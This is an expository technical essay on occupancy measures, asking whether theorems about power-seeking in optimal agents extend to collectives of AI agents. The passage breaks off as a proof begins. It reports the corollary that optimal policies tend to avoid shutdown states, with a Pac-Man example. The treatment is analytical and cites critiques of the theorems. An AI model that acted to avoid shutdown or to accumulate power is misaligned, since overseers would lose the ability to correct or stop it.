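# Occupancy measures as a test of whether power-seeking theorems apply to a collective

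## Markov decision processes, collectives and occupancy measures

An occupancy measure describes a decision-maker's behaviour by the time it can expect to spend in each state of its environment. A family of theorems about power-seeking in artificial intelligence is based on these measures. The theorems concern a single decision-maker that always picks the best course of action for its goal, and they give conditions under which most goals make it optimal to keep options open. No published theorem appears to settle whether they also apply to a group of AI agents that behaves as one optimiser would, so an answer has to draw on research done for other purposes.

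The question has become more pressing because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents rather than a single model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar route from many coordinated AGI agents to superintelligence. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) treat the whole collective as the thing to align, but cite the power-seeking result only when discussing the goals of individual models.

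### A small Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

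Standard definitions of an MDP, such as the one in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), include the reward function and the discount rate. The power-seeking theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues leave both out. They fix a "rewardless MDP", which has only states, actions and transitions, and vary the reward function to learn what is optimal under most reward functions in the same environment.

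The three-outcome example is an invented environment small enough to work through by hand. A cart begins at a start state. If it goes left, it enters corridor L, which leads only to end state a. If it goes right, it enters corridor R, from which it can reach end state b1 or b2. Once the cart reaches an end state, it stays there permanently.

### Visit distributions and expected return

The visit distribution of a policy, also called its state occupancy measure, assigns to each state the expected discounted time that the policy spends there from a given starting state. For a state s it is

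f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the process is in s at time t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure of the policy "right, then b1" is calculated as follows. The cart is at the start at time 0, which contributes 0.9⁰ = 1. At time 1 it is in R, which contributes 0.9. From time 2 onwards it is in b1, which contributes the geometric series 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The same arithmetic gives the measures of two other policies, "left" and "right, then b1 or b2 with equal probability".

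| State | Left | Right, then b1 | Right, then coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 0 | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |

Every column adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted time. Some writers multiply the measure by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1 and its entries can be read as shares, but this makes no substantive difference. Rawat (2026) does this in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, while Turner and colleagues do not.

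The measure is useful because it is all one needs to know about a policy to compute its expected return. The expected return is the sum over times t, and over states s, of γᵗ · P(in s at time t) · R(s), where R(s) is the reward of state s. Adding up over times first, for each state separately, turns this into

expected return = Σₛ f(s) · R(s),

which is the inner product of the visit distribution and the reward function, each written as a list with one entry per state. Suppose R gives 2 to the right-hand corridor, 3 to a, 5 to b1, 1 to b2 and nothing to the other states. Going left then earns 8.1 × 3 = 24.3. "Right, then b1" earns 0.9 × 2 + 8.1 × 5 = 42.3, and the coin-tossing policy earns 1.8 + 20.25 + 4.05 = 26.1. Turner and colleagues define the value of a policy by this formula from the outset. It follows at once that two policies with the same visit distribution earn the same return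 under every reward function that depends only on states.

When rewards depend on actions, we need the state-action occupancy measure x(s, a), which is the expected discounted time spent in state s while taking action a. Liu and Li (2026) present both this measure and the state version in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Summing x(s, a) over the actions gives the state version, f(s). Suppose that b1 contains a bell, which the cart can ring or leave alone without moving. A policy that rings it at every step and a policy that never rings it have the same visit distribution, with 8.1 on b1, but they put that 8.1 on different state-action pairs, so they would earn different amounts if ringing were rewarded. Rawat notes that x(s, a) equals f(s) times the probability of choosing a in s, so dividing x(s, a) by f(s) recovers that probability in any state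 where f(s) is above zero.

Liu and Li give the condition that a list of numbers must meet to be an occupancy measure: the time in each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. In the example, R receives 0.9 × 1 from the start. State b1 receives 0.9 × 0.9 from R and 0.9 × 8.1 from itself, because the cart stays there. These add up to 8.1, matching the time in b1.

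A third version drops discounting and measures where the process spends its time in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines it as the average frequency of each state-action pair over the first T steps as T grows without limit, and considers only policies for which this limit exists. Turner and colleagues get a long-run version for states by multiplying the visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. For "right, then b1", the shares at γ = 0.9 are 0.1 for the start, 0.09 for R and 0.81 for b1. As γ approaches 1, the first two shares approach 0 and b1's share approaches 1, so in this environment the long-run measure gives the probability of ending in each of a, b1 and b2.

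If the process never settles into one state, the long-run measure is spread over several states. Rawat gives the example of a machine that is either good or worn, with a policy of keeping it while it is good and replacing it once it is worn. A good machine wears out with probability one half at each step, and replacement makes it good again. In the long run, the machine is good two thirds of the time. Starting from a good machine, the discounted share at γ = 0.9 is slightly higher, at 0.6897, because discounting gives more weight to early steps. The power-seeking theorems use the discounted state measure for some results and the long-run state measure for others.

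### Describing a collective

A collective is a group of decision-makers acting on one environment. At each step, every member picks an action, and their combined choices, called the joint action, determine the probabilities of the next state. A joint policy is a rule that gives every member's action in each situation. The natural comparison is with a central optimiser, a single decision-maker that sees the whole state and chooses everyone's actions to maximise one reward function.

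*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) gives a formal model in which members can have different information. At each step, every member sees a common observation and its own private observation. A member's policy takes the history of common observations, together with that member's own private observations and past actions, and returns probabilities for its next action. When members randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. The model assumes that all members share one cost function, but the occupancy measure does not require this assumption because the joint policy and the environment determine it.

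If every member sees the full state and all share a reward function, the collective faces what Garrido-Merchán calls a multi-agent MDP (MMDP), which becomes an ordinary MDP when each joint action is treated as a single action. This reduction works for a central planner but can fail when members choose separately, because several joint actions may be equally good and members can't tell from the reduced problem which one the others intend. If members have private observations, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable MDP, and the collective may be unable to do everything a fully informed optimiser could.

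The occupancy measures a collective can produce also depend on whether its members share their randomness. Members can each draw their own random numbers, or they can all act on one draw, for example if one member draws and tells the others. In a variant of the cart example, two members push the cart, each choosing left or right at the start, and it moves only if they agree; otherwise it stays put for a step. With one shared fair coin they always agree, so the cart spends exactly 1 unit of discounted time at the start and goes left or right with equal probability. With two separate fair coins they disagree half the time, and the time at the start rises to 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.82. No pair of separate coins, fair or biased, reproduces the shared-coin measure. To rule out disagreement on the first push, both members must be certain to choose the same direction, and then the cart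 never goes the other way.

The shared-coin measure is the average of the measures for "both push left" and "both push right" (given a fixed choice between b1 and b2). Independent members can produce either of those two measures but not their average. The cart illustrates a general point in Khan and Subramanian, that the set of measures available to members who randomise separately is in general not convex, meaning that it can contain two points without containing the line between them. Members who share a random draw can also produce the measures on that line. For teams that face an adversary, *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) notes that a team with shared randomness can count as a single player.

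Khan and Subramanian use another version of the occupancy measure, defined over pairs of a joint history (everything the members have observed and done so far) and a joint action. Expected cost is again an inner product. Since a history can occur at only one time step, this version keeps the order of events, which the state version discards. It is also at least as fine as the state version, because the probabilities of the underlying states, given the history and joint action, do not depend on the policies. Two collectives that match on histories and actions therefore also match on states. This measure differs from the "occupancy state" that Garrido-Merchán uses for planning in teams, which is the joint probability of the world's state and all the members' histories at one moment.

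None of this determines when a collective counts as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test, under which a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. One of the paper's examples is the actor-critic method in machine learning, where an actor picks actions that a critic scores highly and the critic learns to predict rewards. The pair acts as though it maximises the true reward, although neither part does so alone.

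### Four standards of comparison

"Behaves as one optimiser would" can mean at least four things.

- Equal actions: in every state, including states that neither ever reaches, the collective chooses each joint action with the same probability as the optimiser.
- Equal occupancy measures: from the same starting state, the collective and the optimiser spend the same expected discounted time in each state.
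- Equal outcomes: the collective and the optimiser produce the same outcome lottery, that is, the same probability distribution over outcomes such as end states. A more demanding form requires this to remain true as their goals change.
- Equivalent decision problems: the states and choices open to the collective translate into those open to the optimiser, in such a way that corresponding choices have corresponding consequences and rewards.

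Matching occupancy measures is already an aim in imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recasts one approach to that task as finding a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Equivalence between decision problems is a different requirement, because a decision problem also includes everything the decision-maker could have done but didn't. Liu and Li give one way to state this requirement using occupancy measures. They call a linear map between two MDPs an isomorphism when it maps the set of all occupancy measures that policies can produce in one MDP exactly onto the corresponding set for the other. Two behaviours with the same occupancy measure have only one point of such a set in common.

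Some of the standards follow from others. Suppose that the collective and the optimiser have equal policies and act in the same environment from the same starting state. The probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the probability of the first action, times the probability of the state it leads to, times the probability of the next action, and so on. Each factor comes from either the environment or the policy, so each trajectory has the same probability for both. Adding up the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through state s at time t shows that both have the same probability of being in s at that time. Weighting these probabilities by γᵗ and summing over t gives equal occupancy measures at every discount rate. Multiplying the occupancy measures by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives equal long-run measures and, where the process comes to rest in end states,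 equal probabilities of ending in each.

The last step needs the measures to agree at discount rates approaching 1. Agreement at a single rate is not enough, as another invented example shows. A fair coin sends a traveller to junction u, arriving at time 1, or to junction v, arriving at time 2, and each junction has exits to the end states X and Y. The first policy takes the exit to X with probability 0.9 at u and 0 at v. The second takes it with probability 0 at u and 1 at v. At γ = 0.9 the two policies have identical visit distributions, with 3.645 on X and 4.05 on Y, because the later arrival at v counts for nine tenths as much. But the first policy ends in X with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.5.

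## What the power-seeking theorems compare

The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare sets of visit distributions. Each set contains every distribution a decision-maker could produce from a given state, and comparing the sets shows which choices are optimal for more reward functions. If a collective has the same visit distribution as an optimiser, it matches a single member of one set. Whether the theorems apply to the collective therefore depends on where they use a single member and where they use the whole set.

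### Option sets and copies

A state's option set is the set of visit distributions that a decision-maker can produce by starting there. Turner and colleagues count only deterministic policies that choose based on the current state. In the three-outcome example, the start has three options ("left", "right, then b1" and "right, then b2"), corridor R has two and corridor L has one. Each option is a function of the discount rate γ. For instance, "left" spends γ²/(1 − γ) units of time in outcome a, which is 8.1 at γ = 0.9.

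The start's option set doesn't include the coin-tossing policy, but this doesn't change the best achievable return. The policy's return is the average of the returns from always choosing b1 and always choosing b2, so it is never higher than the better of the two. In the paper, an option is non-dominated if it is strictly better than every other option for at least one reward function at some discount rate between 0 and 1. Some deterministic options are dominated too. For example, if a decision-maker can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them is never the unique best choice. Removing all the dominated options leaves the best achievable return unchanged for every reward function, so parts of the theory use only the non-dominated ones.

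One option set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states in pairs, and leaving all other states alone, turns the second set into part of the first. In the example, swapping L with R and a with b1 turns the only option from L, which is one step in L and then a forever, into one step in R and then b1 forever. This is one of the two options from R, so R's option set contains a copy of L's, plus the option that ends in b2 forever. L's option set can't contain a copy of R's because L has only one option and R has two.

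### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them has to define "most". Turner and colleagues group reward functions into orbits. An orbit contains all the versions of one reward function produced by permuting its rewards among the states.

Suppose the three end states of the example have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the other states have reward 0. Let the discount rate be 1, meaning that only the long-run average reward counts. The three rewards can be assigned in six ways, and going right is optimal for four of them.

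| Reward of a | Reward of b1 | Reward of b2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right, then b1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right, then b2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right, then b1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right, then b2 |

The full orbit also includes versions that put the 10 or the 5 on the start or a corridor, for a total of 30 distinct reward functions. Going right is strictly better for 16 of them and going left for 8, which is again a ratio of two to one. The other 6 put both positive rewards on states that the cart only passes through, so left and right tie.

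A tendency towards one choice over another means that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the first choice as strictly favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Reward functions that favour neither choice count for neither side, and equal numbers on each side satisfy the definition, so "most" can mean exactly half. The four-to-two result in the table is stronger than the definition requires.

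The condition has to hold in every orbit, so it requires no assumption about which reward functions are likely. But each vote counts every permutation equally, and the paper notes that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The votes are also pairwise, so if B tends to have more power than A, and C more than B, it doesn't follow that power increases from A to B to C under most reward functions.

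### The swapping argument

The table illustrates the argument behind the proofs. If going left is strictly better than going right under some reward function, then a has a higher reward than both b1 and b2. After the rewards of a and b1 are swapped, going left earns b1's old reward, and going right earns at least a's old reward, because b1 now has it. So going right is now strictly better.

Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. No two of them share a partner, because making the same exchange again restores the original. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. In the table, the first row's partner is the third, and the second row's is the fifth. The two remaining rows, in which b2 has the highest reward, are each other's partners, and both favour right. These two rows are the surplus, which exists because going right offers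 an option with no counterpart on the left.

The general proof has the same form. Let A be a set of options and B a set that contains a copy of A, and suppose that the best option in A is strictly better than the best in B. Exchanging rewards according to the copy gives a chain of comparisons:

best of A after the exchange ≤ best of B before < best of A before ≤ best of B after.

The middle step is the assumption. The last step holds because B contains a copy of everything in A, so after the exchange B can earn whatever A earned before it. The first step applies the same reasoning to the exchange in reverse, which works because a pairwise exchange is its own inverse. This is why the definition of a copy allows only pairwise exchanges.

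### POWER

The paper's measure of how much a decision-maker can achieve from a state is called POWER. For a state s and discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected return from s under reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the decision-maker is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a weighted average reward per step. Without it, the measure would generally grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

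Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the decision-maker can choose between two lasting options has POWER 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. Corridors L and R in the three-outcome example have these values at every discount rate.

The timing of rewards can produce values in between. Turner and colleagues consider a state where the decision-maker can stay or step back and forth to a neighbouring state in which it can't stay. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is below 2/3 because, when the neighbour has the higher reward, the decision-maker can collect that reward only on every other step.

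POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. For example, if only the dead end ever has a reward, it has the most POWER. The theorems about POWER therefore also use votes. They permute the distribution as they would a single reward function, and count the permuted distributions under which one state has more POWER than another.

### The three results

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If the option set of state s contains a copy of the non-dominated options of state s′, then s tends to have at least as much POWER as s′ at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then s′ does not tend to have at least as much POWER as s at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Corridors R and L meet both conditions, with "b2 forever" as the extra option.

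Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, x and y, in the same state s. Its basic condition is that the options that begin with x contain a copy of the options that begin with y. If, in addition, taking y never leads back to s, then x tends to lead to states with at least as much POWER as y does. Given the same basic condition, x tends to be optimal over y if, from s, the decision-maker can reach the states that follow x or y only by taking x or y there, or an action with identical effects. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. As before, a non-dominated option outside the copy rules out the reverse at rates strictly between 0 and 1.

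The swapping argument needs the condition about routes because an action is optimal only if it beats every alternative, not just the one under comparison. Suppose the start had a third action that led straight to b1. After the swap, b1 might have the highest reward, but the third action would reach it sooner than going right through the corridor. Neither left nor right would then be optimal. The original example has no such shortcut, so Proposition 6.9 applies, and going right tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER.

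Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that these two propositions need "hard-to-satisfy". The copy has to match step by step, so even a small difference in timing can rule it out. If the right-hand route had two corridor states in a row instead of one, no exchange of labels would turn "left" into one of the options on the right, and Proposition 6.9 would not apply. Its conclusion could also fail. Going right would be better only if γ times the higher of the rewards of b1 and b2 exceeded the reward of a, so for any γ below one half, going left would be optimal in four of the six rows of the table.

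Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering only average reward, which makes the time spent on the way irrelevant. It uses the long-run version of the visit distribution. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run distributions that the decision-maker can produce from s. The theorem has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- The non-dominated long-run distributions outside D and D′ spend no time in any state that D or D′ uses.

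Policies that maximise average reward then tend to end up in D rather than D′. If D has a non-dominated distribution outside the copy, the reverse tendency does not hold. In the example with the longer corridor, D′ contains "all time in a", and D contains "all time in b1" and "all time in b2", so the theorem applies.

According to one corollary, if a decision-maker can settle permanently in any of several states, policies that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any particular one. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so optimal policies in those models tend to avoid it. In the paper's example from the video game *Pac-Man*, moving left means being caught by a ghost, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. If the rules of the game stay fixed and the reward function varies, avoiding the ghost tends to be optimal. The corollary doesn't describe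 the route, so a robot that maximises average reward may still pass through a state where it tends not to settle.

All three results assume perfect optimisation in a finite MDP. In a revised version of the paper, Turner and colleagues add that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they expect this to "seriously constrain" the theory's applicability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory by replacing optimality with a condition on how choices respond to permuted goals. Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that they are too weak to support the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that power can't rank all the options an agent might face.

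### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker can go north, to a state with POWER 3/4, or north-east, to a state with POWER 2/3, assuming uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1. Going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

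An invented environment with the same numbers shows how this can happen. Going north leads to a state u, where the decision-maker can stay forever or move on to v. Going north-east leads directly to v, which has exits to the end states y and z. From u, the decision-maker can settle in u, y or z, so the POWER of u is the expected maximum of three uniform draws, which is 3/4. From v, it can settle only in y or z, so the POWER of v is 2/3. Yet going north is best only if u has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the best destination is y or z, and reaching it through u takes one step longer.

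The delay matters because the calculation treats optimal behaviour at a discount rate of 1 as the limit of optimal behaviour as γ approaches 1. In that limit, the extra step reduces the total discounted reward by the destination's reward minus u's reward. If only the average reward counted, the two routes to y or z would tie.

POWER is an average, so it reflects how much the extra option is worth when it is useful, while the probability of being optimal reflects only how often that happens. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply here, because the options that begin with north reach y and z a step late and so contain no copy of those that begin with north-east. The paper identifies a type of fork where the two measures agree. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to maximise average reward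 and to lead to more POWER.

### Visit distributions and actions

The main conditions of the theorems compare sets of visit distributions. The conclusion of Theorem 6.13 is also about visit distributions, since it describes where a policy spends its time in the long run. But Proposition 6.9 concludes that one action tends to be optimal over another, so a collective may need to match more than visit distributions for that result to apply.

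Turner and colleagues prove that the probability that an action is optimal in state s equals the probability that some visit distribution beginning with that action is optimal. Suppose a visit distribution from s is optimal for some reward function. A policy that produces it must choose optimally in every state it visits, but it may choose badly in states it never visits. Replacing those bad choices with optimal ones gives a fully optimal policy with the same first action and visit distribution. Whether the action is optimal in s therefore doesn't depend on what the original policy would have done in states it never reaches.

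A visit distribution also determines the first action, except for differences that don't affect the next state. Its expansion in powers of γ starts with 1 for the starting state, followed by γ times the probability of each possible next state. So if two policies have the same visit distribution from s at every discount rate, their first actions lead to each next state with the same probability.

The same is not true of later actions. In the earlier example of the traveller and the two junctions, suppose the traveller arrives at time 1 whichever way the coin falls. One policy goes from u to X and from v to Y, and another goes from u to Y and from v to X. Their visit distributions from the start are identical at every discount rate, but they choose differently at both junctions. Applying Proposition 6.9 to the choice at u requires the visit distributions that start from u, rather than those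 from the original starting state.

### One behaviour, a map from goals, or an option set

Someone could argue that the theorems apply to a collective because it matches a single agent in a particular behaviour, in how its behaviour changes with its goals, or in the options available to it. These three kinds of match support different conclusions.

Matching a central optimiser in one row of the table does not determine how often a collective goes right across all six. In the row where a has reward 5, b1 has 10 and b2 has 0, the optimiser goes right and then to b1. If the collective does the same, the two have identical visit distributions at every discount rate. But if the collective goes left in the other five rows, it goes right for only one of the six reward functions, while the optimiser goes right for four.

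A goal-to-behaviour map is the rule by which a change in goals changes behaviour. If a collective produces an optimal visit distribution for every reward function in an orbit, it goes right whenever right is strictly better and left whenever left is strictly better. Its count is then the same as the optimiser's, so the tendency holds for the collective too, however its members reach their joint decision. The whole map matters because the swapping argument pairs each reward function with an altered version and relies on the best choice moving from left to right between them. If a collective's behaviour doesn't follow the change in rewards, the pairing shows nothing about what the collective does.

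POWER, by contrast, depends on the option set. Its formula averages the best return available under each reward function, so the decision-maker's actual behavior doesn't affect it. A collective that always goes left still has POWER 2/3 in corridor R if it could reach both b1 and b2 from there.

A collective can also match an optimiser's behaviour while having less POWER. Suppose that entering b2 requires a permission that no member of the collective can obtain. In the row where b1 has reward 10, the collective goes to b1, as the optimiser does, but its POWER in corridor R is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Going right is optimal for the collective in only three of the six rows, because it can't enter b2 and so b1 must have a higher reward than a. This would still meet Turner and colleagues' definition of a tendency, which allows a tie, but going right would no longer be optimal in more rows than going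 left.

If every member sees the full state, the collective and the optimiser have the same option set. Any deterministic joint policy consists of one deterministic policy for each member, so the members can carry it out without a shared coin. A shared coin would add only mixtures of these policies, and a mixture is never better than the best policy in it, so lacking a shared coin does not reduce POWER. This result may not hold when members have different information, a case closer to the version of POWER that the paper defines for imperfect decision-makers.

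A collective that matches the map for every reward function and discount rate always behaves optimally. It must therefore be able to produce every non-dominated option, since each is the only best option for some reward function at some discount rate. But having every option doesn't guarantee that a collective matches the map, because it may choose badly among them.

Having the same option sets is close to facing the same decision problem. Turner proves that a deterministic environment can be reconstructed from the non-dominated options of all its states, up to a relabelling of states and actions. The method gives a reward of 1 to one state at a time and computes the best return from every state. With the reward on b1 and γ = 0.9, the best return is 10 from b1, 9 from R, 8.1 from the start and 0 from every other state. Each step away from b1 multiplies the return by 0.9, so R must be one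 step from b1 and the start two. Repeating this for every state recovers all the possible moves.

The reconstruction can fail when actions have random effects. Suppose the start had an extra action that sent the cart to L with probability p and to R otherwise. Its return would lie between the returns from going left and going right, so it would never be strictly best, and the non-dominated options would be the same for every p. A collective and an optimiser could therefore have the same non-dominated options in every state and still face different decision problems.

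## The case that matching occupancy measures is enough

The power-seeking theorems are about a behaviour's expected return under reward functions that depend only on states. A collective with the same visit distribution as a central optimiser therefore has the same expected return under every such reward function, whatever happens inside the collective. Imitation learning researchers proved most of the results behind this argument, for purposes unrelated to power-seeking.

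### Equal returns under every reward

Equal visit distributions give equal returns, and the converse holds. An indicator reward gives 1 in state s and 0 in every other state, so a behaviour's return under it is f(s), the behaviour's discounted time in s. Two behaviours that earn the same return under every indicator reward therefore spend the same discounted time in every state. In the cart example, the returns under six indicator rewards give a whole column of the table of visit distributions.

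Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) use indicator rewards in this way in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. Their learner watches an expert and knows only that the true reward is a weighted average of certain basis rewards. It has to do at least as well as the expert whatever the weights are. If the basis consists of one indicator for each state-action pair, a policy's returns on the basis are its state-action occupancy measure. The learner's and the expert's measures both add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a learner whose measure is at least as high in every entry must match the expert's exactly and cannot beat the expert.

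Matching returns on a smaller set of basis rewards constrains a policy less. In a driving simulator with basis rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one of the rewards and mediocre on the other two. The learned policies earned as much as each expert on that expert's own reward, and more than the expert on average when the basis rewards were weighted at random. Equal returns under one reward function thus left much of the driving undetermined, and the case for occupancy matching depends on equal returns under every reward function.

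*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* arrives at the same standard through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. The paper proves that if the inferred reward can be any function of states and actions, with no penalty for complexity, the trained policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In the proof, each state-action pair has a constraint that the learner must spend as much time there as the expert, and the pair's reward is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Exact matching is impractical in a large environment because a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs, and the learner would have to avoid all of those. The practical algorithm therefore minimises a distance between the two measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several agents,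 restates this objective.

Imitation learners match state-action measures, but the power-seeking theorems need only the state version.

### Every collective matches some single controller

The members of a collective can remember past events, take turns, hold votes or follow one random draw for a long time. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, can do none of this. But Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount rate below 1, every history-dependent policy has the same state-action occupancy measure as some memoryless one. They define a policy as any function from histories to action probabilities, however it is computed, so the definition covers a committee as well as a single program.

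The memoryless policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/f(s), the share of discounted time in s that the original policy spends taking a. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, here called "wait" and "stop". The original policy waits a fixed number of times and then stops. With two waits and γ = 0.9, it spends 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 units of discounted time in the state, including 1.9 spent waiting. The memoryless policy therefore waits with probability p = 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, at every step. Its expected discounted waiting time is p/(1 − 0.9p), which is also 1.9. The two policies can still behave differently in a single run, since the original always waits exactly twice, while the memoryless one may stop at once or wait twenty times.

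Syed and colleagues had already proved a central step for finite MDPs: any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow condition is the occupancy measure of the memoryless policy found by this division. In states that the original policy never visits, the division is 0/0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign equal probabilities to the actions in those states and note that the choice is arbitrary. It matters only to those who require the two policies to act the same way in states the original never visits.

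The memoryless policy generally depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a waiting probability of 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. A controller that matches a collective at one rate may fail to match it at another, so the argument requires fixing the rate first.

The result applies even to collectives whose members have private information. Averaging over that information and the members' random draws gives the probability of each joint action after each history of states and joint actions. If members influence the next state only through their joint action, this average is a policy as Laroche and colleagues define it. Every such collective therefore has the same occupancy measure as some single controller that sees the whole state. This is true even of agents that permanently obstruct one another. A match supports a claim about power-seeking only if the matching single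 agent is an optimiser.

### Which measures an optimiser can have

At a fixed discount rate, the visit distributions that policies of any kind can produce are the weighted averages of the options in the option set. They form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and options at its corners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding geometry for state-action measures. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the optimal measures are the points of the polytope farthest in that direction. These points form a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger side or the whole polytope. If a measure is optimal for some reward function, every point on the smallest face containing that measure earns the same return under that reward function.

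A measure in the relative interior lies on no face except the whole polytope. ("Relative" allows for a polytope that is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space.) Such a measure is a weighted average of all the options, with every weight above zero. Its return is the same weighted average of their returns, which can equal the largest return only if all the returns are equal. The measure is therefore optimal only for reward functions that give every option the same return.

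Suppose a collective in the three-outcome example ends in a, b1 and b2 with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table compares this behaviour with three others by average reward alone.

| Probability of a | Probability of b1 | Probability of b2 | Optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | b1's reward is at least as high as the other two |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | b1 and b2 have equal rewards, at least as high as a's |
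| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | a and b1 have equal rewards, at least as high as b2's |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | all three rewards are equal |

The collective in the last row optimises no reward function that distinguishes the three outcomes. Although it seems to strongly prefer a, an optimiser that preferred a even slightly would go there every time. Like every collective, it matches a single controller, but the only optimiser it matches is indifferent between the three outcomes.

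With discounting, options can tie even when the rewards of the end states differ. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 1 for a, 9 for the right-hand corridor and 0 for every other state, going left earns 8.1 × 1 and going right earns 0.9 × 9, so all three options earn 8.1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise the reward functions that produce such ties. If a measure lies in the relative interior and the decision-maker maximises plain return, the measure is optimal only under "potential shaping", where each state has a potential η(s) and the reward at each step is η(s) minus γ times the expected potential of the next state. In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so every behaviour earns η(start) in expectation, which is 8.1 in this example.

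A collective like the one in the last row could still match an optimiser whose objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the chosen actions are. Many learning algorithms add such a bonus. In a single three-way choice with a bonus of weight 1, the optimal probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Choosing a with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05, a ratio of 18 to 1, is then exactly optimal if a's reward exceeds each of the others by ln 18, or about 2.89. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with an entropy bonus on actions, every optimal measure lies in the relative interior. But Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for plain return, so matching an optimiser with an entropy bonus is not enough to show that the theorems apply.

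### Matching over a whole orbit

A short general proof shows that, as in the three-outcome example, a collective inherits the optimiser's power-seeking tendency if it matches the optimiser's occupancy measures over a whole orbit and each reward function has a unique optimum.

Put the collective and the optimiser in the same environment, and give both of them each reward function R in the orbit in turn. Let c(R) be the long-run distribution that the collective produces and d(R) the optimal one. Suppose that d(R) is unique and that c(R) = d(R) for every R in the orbit. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run distributions that meet the conditions of Theorem 6.13, with D containing a copy of D′. Then

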